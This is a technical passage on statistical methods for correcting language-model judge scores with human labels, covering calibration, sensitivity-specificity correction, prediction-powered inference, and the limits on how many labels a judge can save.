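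Even when isotonic regression works, it narrows the range of scores. In the hospital study, the best and worst systems differed by 29% before calibration and by 13% afterwards. Bassett and colleagues explain that the correction raised all the scores, but none could exceed 5. The corrected scores also cluster around the average, as they did in Lyu and Thompson's audit. This clustering is why Subasic and colleagues found lower errors but a worse match to the human distribution. An evaluator who wants the best guess for each output can use isotonic regression, while quantile matching is better for reporting how many outputs would get each score.

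### Correcting for length and other features

A map that uses only the judge's score treats a long answer and a short one with the same score alike. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe a method called Bridge that can tell them apart. They assume that people have a latent score Z_h for each answer and that the judge's latent score is

Z_j = βZ_h + γX,

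where X is a feature such as length and γ is its effect on the judge. With several features, each has its own γ. Solving for the human score gives

Z_h = (Z_j − γX) / β.

The evaluator first needs the probability that the judge would give each possible rating. Some models output these probabilities directly. For others, Maia Polo and colleagues asked the judge up to 50 times and counted the answers. The evaluator then converts the probabilities into a latent score Z_j and chooses the β, γ and thresholds between ratings that make the human ratings in the sample most likely.

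Suppose the judge gives two answers the same latent score of 1, but one is of average length and the other is one standard deviation longer. If β is 1 and γ is −0.5, the average-length answer keeps its score of 1 and the longer one rises to 1.5. With a threshold of 0 for "acceptable", the predicted acceptance rates are 73% and 82%. A map based on the score alone would leave the answers tied. Bridge can also reverse the judge's order, because it uses information beyond the score.

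Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges and between 20 and 320 human labels, using ratings from BiGGen Bench and votes from Chatbot Arena. Bridge predicted the human judgements better than the uncorrected judges did, and at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression. This included BiGGen Bench, where Subasic and colleagues found that errors stayed high after every correction. The two results are compatible because a correction can reduce errors and still leave them large. Most of the gain came from the version without features, which only rescales the judge's probabilities. It is difficult to estimate many feature effects with so few labels.

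In a separate analysis with more data, all six judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did. The effect was largest for GPT-4.1-nano and smallest for GPT-4.1. On Chatbot Arena, people also valued creative and engaging answers more than the judges did, while the judges gave more weight to bold text. The finding about length is compatible with the common complaint that judges favour long answers, because a judge can score long answers higher than short ones and still favour them less than people do. Removing such a judge's preference for length would move it further from human preferences.

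The length effect may also come from random errors in the judge's scores. The model assumes that the judge's score reflects the human score exactly, apart from the listed features. If people tend to prefer longer answers, length helps predict their ratings whenever the judge's score is noisy, so the judge will appear to undervalue length even if it doesn't. The correction may still improve predictions, but γ isn't proof of a bias. Maia Polo and colleagues warn against interpreting the estimates as causal and note that leaving out an important feature can distort them.

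Isotonic regression can also use added features. Landesberg and Narayan first predict the human score from the judge's score and the answer's length, then apply isotonic regression to that prediction. In their experiments, this improved the ranking, which correcting the judge's score alone could not have done.

### Combining many judges with a few human comparisons

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is a method for ranking chatbots from pairwise comparisons when language models supply most of the verdicts. It first removes each judge's preference for the answer in a certain position. For judge k, the model is

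ln(odds that i beats j) = s_i − s_j + a × b_k,

where s_i and s_j are the judge's latent scores for the two chatbots, a is 1 if i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b_k is the judge's position bias. Suppose a judge prefers chatbot i in 80% of comparisons when i comes first and in 60% when it comes second. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Half their sum is 0.90, which is the gap in scores, and half their difference is 0.49, which is the position bias. Without the bias, the judge would prefer i 71% of the time.

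DIAL then combines the judges' corrected scores into a consensus and uses human comparisons to adjust it. In the simplest version, the human scores equal the consensus multiplied by a single number c. The comparisons determine c, and therefore how far apart the chatbots' scores are, but the ranking still comes from the judges unless c is negative, which would reverse it. A more flexible version fits the human comparisons and the judges' verdicts together, so the comparisons can also change the ranking. It gives the judges the weight that is estimated to best predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

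Cai and colleagues calculate when relying on the judges reduces error. Fitting N chatbots from n human comparisons alone adds about (N − 1)/(2n) to the expected logarithmic loss. Fitting only c adds 1/(2n), plus a fixed penalty for any real difference between the consensus and human preferences. With 20 chatbots and 800 comparisons, the added errors are 0.012 and 0.0006 before the penalty, so the judges help if the penalty is below about 0.011. With 8,000 comparisons, the penalty would have to be below 0.0011. Judges are therefore most useful when human votes are scarce, and giving them a fixed weight eventually does harm as votes accumulate.

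The tests of DIAL used 21 judges and more than 410,000 verdicts. On Chatbot Arena data for 20 chatbots, DIAL produced rankings close to those from separate human votes, even with few human comparisons. Human votes alone needed at least 800 comparisons to give finite scores in every test, because with fewer votes some chatbots had won or lost all their comparisons against the rest. Adding a mild prior to the human-only fit would also have kept the scores finite, but the main comparison doesn't include such a fit.

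With 800 or more comparisons, a simpler method did about as well as DIAL. It ranks the chatbots from the human votes, then uses isotonic regression to combine that ranking with the judges' consensus. Its Kendall's tau with the separate human ranking stayed within 0.013 of DIAL's and was slightly higher at 3,200 comparisons. DIAL's advantage is therefore clearest with a few hundred votes or fewer. DIAL also treats people as a single group, so a correction that works overall can fail for some of them.

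### How many judges the labels can support

With several judges, an evaluator can learn which response people usually prefer for each combination of verdicts. For example, people might usually prefer B when judges 1 and 4 choose B and judge 2 calls a tie. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of judges. Seven judges that can each answer "A", "B" or "tie" produce 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, so 400 human labels would leave most combinations without an example. A weighted sum of the seven verdicts requires fitting only seven weights and a constant.

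In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared simple methods, such as averages and weighted sums, with the full table of combinations. They used seven judges and four benchmarks, and fitted each method with 20 to 800 labels. The simple methods had lower squared errors in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can recognise answers that follow instructions, the error with 300 labels was 0.186 for the simple methods and 0.203 for the table. On Chatbot Arena votes, the errors with 400 labels were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.233. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25, which is not much worse, so for those votes the weakness of the judges mattered far more than the choice of method.

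When Zhu and colleagues let the data decide how many judges to include in the table, the answer was usually well below seven:

| Benchmark | Fewest labels | Average number of judges | Most labels | Average number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 2.6 | 800 | 3.6 |
| LLMBar | 20 | 2.4 | 300 | 4.1 |
| SummEval | 32 | 1.5 | 800 | 2.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | 50 | 2.4 | 400 | 2.7 |

These label counts cover only the fitting. Zhu and colleagues used another 200 to 600 labels per benchmark to order the judges and to choose among the fitted methods. For a real project, they suggest using about a quarter of the labels to order the judges, half for fitting and a quarter for the final choice.

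A full table is worthwhile when combinations of verdicts carry information that the single verdicts don't, and when the labels cover those combinations. Zhu and colleagues created artificial data in which the right answer depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts. With 16 labels for fitting, 77% of test items had a combination absent from the sample, and the squared error was 0.224. By 512 labels every combination had appeared, and with 1,024 the error was 0.061. They found little sign of such patterns on the real benchmarks.

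Li seems to reach the opposite conclusion about panel size, recommending that evaluators keep every judge instead of selecting the most accurate ones. On RewardBench 2, the loss after calibration was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with the best five. But Li gives each judge a single weight, so an extra judge adds one number to estimate and doesn't multiply the number of combinations. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its verdicts. Li also reports that about 30 labels were enough for beta calibration, which fits three numbers. The doubt about Li's labels applies to both results, so a team with 30 labels would be safer using one good judge and a simple correction until it has enough ratings to test whether a second judge helps.

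## Correcting averages and win rates computed from a judge

Developers often need only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would accept or how often people prefer the new version to the old one. They can then correct that average without adjusting the judge's individual scores.

A judge that is right about most answers can still get the average wrong. Suppose people would accept 500 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers. The judge accepts 90% of those 500, but it also accepts 30% of the other 500. It is right 80% of the time, yet it accepts 450 + 150 = 600 answers, so the developer sees an acceptance rate of 60% instead of 50%. Scoring more answers would not correct this error, though it would make the estimate look more precise.

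### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

A judge's sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that it accepts, here 0.9. Its specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects, here 0.7. If θ is the true share of acceptable answers, then

observed share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

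In the example, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. For a win rate, sensitivity is how often the judge picks system A when people prefer A, and specificity is how often it picks B when people prefer B.

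This judge overestimates the true share when it is below 75% and underestimates it when it is above. At 75%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The judge also understates improvements. If the true share rises from 50% to 60%, the observed share rises only from 60% to 66%.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers at the same rate. Here it is 0.6, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 6.

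### Uncertainty in the error rates

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and this adds uncertainty. Let p be the observed share among n answers, q₁ the sensitivity estimated from m₁ acceptable answers, and q₀ the specificity estimated from m₀ unacceptable ones. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / J².

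With 1,000 judged answers and no correction, the usual 95% interval runs from 57% to 63% and misses the true value of 50%. With the correction and 200 human labels, half of them on acceptable answers, it runs from about 40% to 60%. Judging a million answers would narrow the interval only to about 41% to 59%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Lee and colleagues give an example where about 200 labels bring the width below 10 points, but the estimated true share there is zero, so the interval can extend only upward.

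The 200 labels would give a narrower interval without the judge. If people rated 200 random answers, the interval would run from 43% to 57%. When the true share is 50% and a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for this correction to beat using the labels directly. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

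The correction reduces bias. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six chatbots' win rates on Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits of the data, the corrected estimates had less bias for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

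Results on questions with right answers are no more encouraging. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Even with unlimited free judge scores, the correction would have saved human labels for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. A judge's accuracy predicted the savings poorly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly.

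### Prediction-powered inference

The sensitivity-specificity formula uses human labels to measure the judge's errors but not to estimate the share directly. Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them for both. The evaluator takes the judge's average score over all outputs and adds the average of human score minus judge score on a random labelled subset.

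Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers, and people label a random 100 of them. In this subset, people accept 65% and the judge accepts 72%. The estimate is

0.70 + (0.65 − 0.72) = 0.63.

The judge overestimated by 7 points on the subset, and because the subset is random, it probably overestimates by about as much on the rest. The evaluator doesn't need to know why. The method also works for ratings, where the difference might be 0.4 points on a five-point scale. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for yes/no labels at any sample size, an advantage over the sensitivity-specificity formula, which can be biased when the error rates come from a small sample.

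If the n labelled outputs are a small part of all N, the variance is approximately

Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n.

The first term is tiny when N is large, so the judge helps if the differences vary less than the human labels. Suppose the judge and people disagree on 15 of the 100 answers: the judge accepts 11 that people reject and rejects 4 that people accept. The variance of the differences is 0.145, compared with 0.228 for the human labels. The 95% margin of error falls from 9.3 points to 7.5, which would take about 155 human labels to achieve without the judge. But if they disagreed on 31 answers, 19 one way and 12 the other, the variance would be 0.305, and using the judge would make the estimate less precise.

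A refinement prevents this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the subset).

A weight of 1 gives the basic method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With the best weight, n labels are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores. In the example with 15 disagreements, ρ² is 0.44 and the best weight is about 0.7. The estimate becomes 63.6%, and the 100 labels are worth about 177.

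The earlier judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 also becomes useful with this method. All the intervals below use 1,000 judged answers, 200 random human labels, or both:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| Judge with sensitivity-specificity correction | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Human labels alone | 50% | 43% to 57% |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 50% | 44% to 56% |

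The gain over human labels alone is small, which is typical. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, where adding the judge is equivalent to having roughly 1.5 times as many human labels, and never if it is below 0.2. In the audit of workers' ratings, the judges explained at most 8.5% of the variation, so they could hardly help. The gain also depends on the number of judged outputs. With 30 labels, 300 judged outputs and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 labels. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels for each system, because the best weight is hard to estimate from only a few labels.

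The same idea works for more complicated averages. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to search engines, where people label individual documents but the evaluator wants the average share of relevant results per query.

### Reusing old labels

One advantage of the sensitivity-specificity formula is that it can work with labels from a different set of answers. Suppose an evaluator labelled last year's answers and found 75% acceptable. The judge also accepted 75% of them, because at that rate its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. This year the judge accepts 60%. The average difference between the judge's verdicts and the old labels is zero, so basic prediction-powered inference leaves the estimate at 60%. The sensitivity-specificity formula correctly gives 50%.

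This works only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same. If this year's bad answers are more convincing, specificity will have fallen and the formula will overestimate the true share. A fresh random sample of labels removes the need for either assumption.

### A judge that hid an improvement

Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, an open-source Python package that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. In one demonstration, a student building a program for practising job interviews adds about two dozen rules for plainer writing to the program's instructions. The student then has a judge score the old and new feedback on 60 practice sessions, with a maximum score of 25 points.

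The judge's scores show no improvement. The new version scores 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The student then scores both versions of the feedback for 15 randomly chosen sessions. The intraclass correlation between the student's scores and the judge's is 0.83, high enough that most researchers would trust the judge. But the corrected result is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

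The judge gave longer feedback higher scores, and the new rules made the feedback shorter. This bias didn't show up in the high correlation because a judge's scores can track quality well across sessions and still favour one version by a point or so. The data are synthetic. Arawjo set the true gain at 1.5 points and built in the length bias. Over 60 random repetitions, the judge alone showed an average gain of 0.24 points, while the corrected estimate averaged 1.46. The correction changed the verdict in about 63% of the repetitions, so a student with 15 labels could still have missed the improvement.

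A second demonstration, on real essays, shows the opposite mistake. Six language models scored 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On 30 essays per topic, the averages agreed with trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. The corrected test gave p = 0.31. When Arawjo repeated it with 300 different random selections of labelled essays, 5% showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce.

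In simulations with five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random noise. High agreement therefore doesn't justify skipping the correction.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that estimating the effect of length on a judge and subtracting it helps only if length doesn't matter to the people whose preferences form the reference. It helped on LLMBar, where length was irrelevant to quality. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt and reference rankings by GPT-4, longer answers did rank higher, and removing the length effect lowered the share of top-two answers found from 58% to 52%. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require knowing whether length matters to people, because it measures the whole gap between the judge and people, whatever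 causes it.

But it does depend on how the evaluator chooses and uses the labelled outputs. They have to be a random sample, and when two versions answer the same prompts, people should label both answers to each sampled prompt. The evaluator also can't use the same labels to improve the judge's instructions, because a judge tuned on those outputs will make fewer mistakes on them than on other outputs, and the correction will be too small.

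### Comparing two systems

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, the observed difference in acceptance shares is J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times the true difference, so it is too small but has the right sign. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that evaluators can then rank systems without any human labels, provided the judge is more likely to accept good answers than bad ones.

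They also prove that this fails with three or more score levels. Suppose a judge gives system X 35% ones, 30% twos and 35% threes, and gives system Y 20%, 65% and 15%. If the judge is always right, X is better, with an average of 2.00 against 1.95. If the judge's only error is giving a 1 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 2, the true averages are about 2.08 for X and 2.11 for Y, so Y is better. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which kind of judge produced them.

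Even with yes/no verdicts, the ranking can be wrong if the judge makes different mistakes on each system. Suppose people accept 50% of system A's answers and 55% of system B's. For A, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it accepts 60%. For B, both are 0.8, perhaps because B writes less confidently, so the judge accepts 53%. B is 5 points better but looks 7 points worse. If the evaluator corrects both figures with A's error rates, they become 50% and 38%, and B looks 12 points worse. The correction increases the error because it divides the 7-point gap by J, which is 0.6 for A.

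Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, and a third, Mistral Large, judged whether the answers were correct. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
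| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Only prediction-powered inference clearly got the sign of the lead right, and even its interval excluded the true value.

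Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. Systems A and B in the example both have a J of 0.6, but sharing still fails because their sensitivities and specificities differ. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet sharing error rates gave Gemma a significant deficit of 8.9 points, although the models were within 0.3 points of each other. The safest approach is to label a random sample of each system's answers, which roughly doubles the labelling.

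### The limit on saved labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge usually cannot replace most of the human labels needed to evaluate each of the newest systems. For yes/no verdicts, no unbiased method that relies on a random labelled sample can make n human labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels, however many outputs the judge scores. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

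A judge can have high agreement with human labels and still not reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes 10 mistakes in grading them. In the best case, it rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Half its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels used with the judge give an estimate at most as precise as 180 labels would without it. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything. It still makes only 10 mistakes, but ρ is 0 and it saves no labels.

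Comparing the judge's agreement with the system's success rate makes more sense for quizzes than for preferences. A chatbot may win only 50% of its comparisons while the judge agrees with people on 80%. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, but the basic formula does. If the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is 0.6 and each human label is worth 1.56 labels used without the judge. Agreement would have to exceed about 85% for each label to be worth more than two.

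Dorner and colleagues' results were consistent with this. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots and expert votes were the reference, using its verdicts nearly doubled the effective number of expert labels in some cases but never more than doubled it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the effective number of labels more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7b. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped somewhat.

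The limit is less strict when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated system, each label could be worth up to four labels used without the judge. The models in these experiments are now old, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the system it evaluates.

### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections move the judge's average towards the human labels, so any bias in the labels stays in the result. When the target is the share of users who prefer answer A, careless votes are errors but sincere votes for B are not. If 70% prefer A and a tenth of the votes are random clicks, the expected share for A is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 68%. More votes would make the estimate more precise but not bring its expected value closer to 70%.

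For questions with a right answer, such as whether a chatbot's medical advice is accurate, human raters also have a sensitivity and a specificity. Suppose 60% of the answers are accurate, and raters accept 95% of these but also 15% of the inaccurate ones. They accept 63% of all answers (0.57 + 0.06), which is also the figure that prediction-powered inference would estimate. If the raters' error rates are known, the earlier formula recovers the true share: (0.63 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 60%.

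The raters' mistakes also distort the judge's apparent error rates. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would appear to have 0.84 and 0.65 when compared with these raters, because it sometimes disagrees with them when they are wrong. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for this under one additional assumption, conditional independence, which means that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes both among accurate answers and among inaccurate ones. The evaluator can then calculate how often the judge and the raters should agree by accident and solve for the judge's true error rates.

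The assumption fails if, for example, both the judge and the raters trust confident writing. Suppose the judge accepts every inaccurate answer that the raters accept, along with some others. Its true sensitivity and specificity are still 0.9 and 0.7, but the correction would estimate them as about 0.99 and 0.83 because it treats the mistakes the judge shares with the raters as evidence of the judge's accuracy.

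Correcting the estimate also requires the raters' error rates. One label per answer isn't enough to determine them, so Choi and colleagues suggest collecting repeated ratings or having experts check a sample. Only the expert checks can reveal a mistake that all the raters make, and a few hundred of them may improve the final estimate more than thousands of additional ordinary labels.
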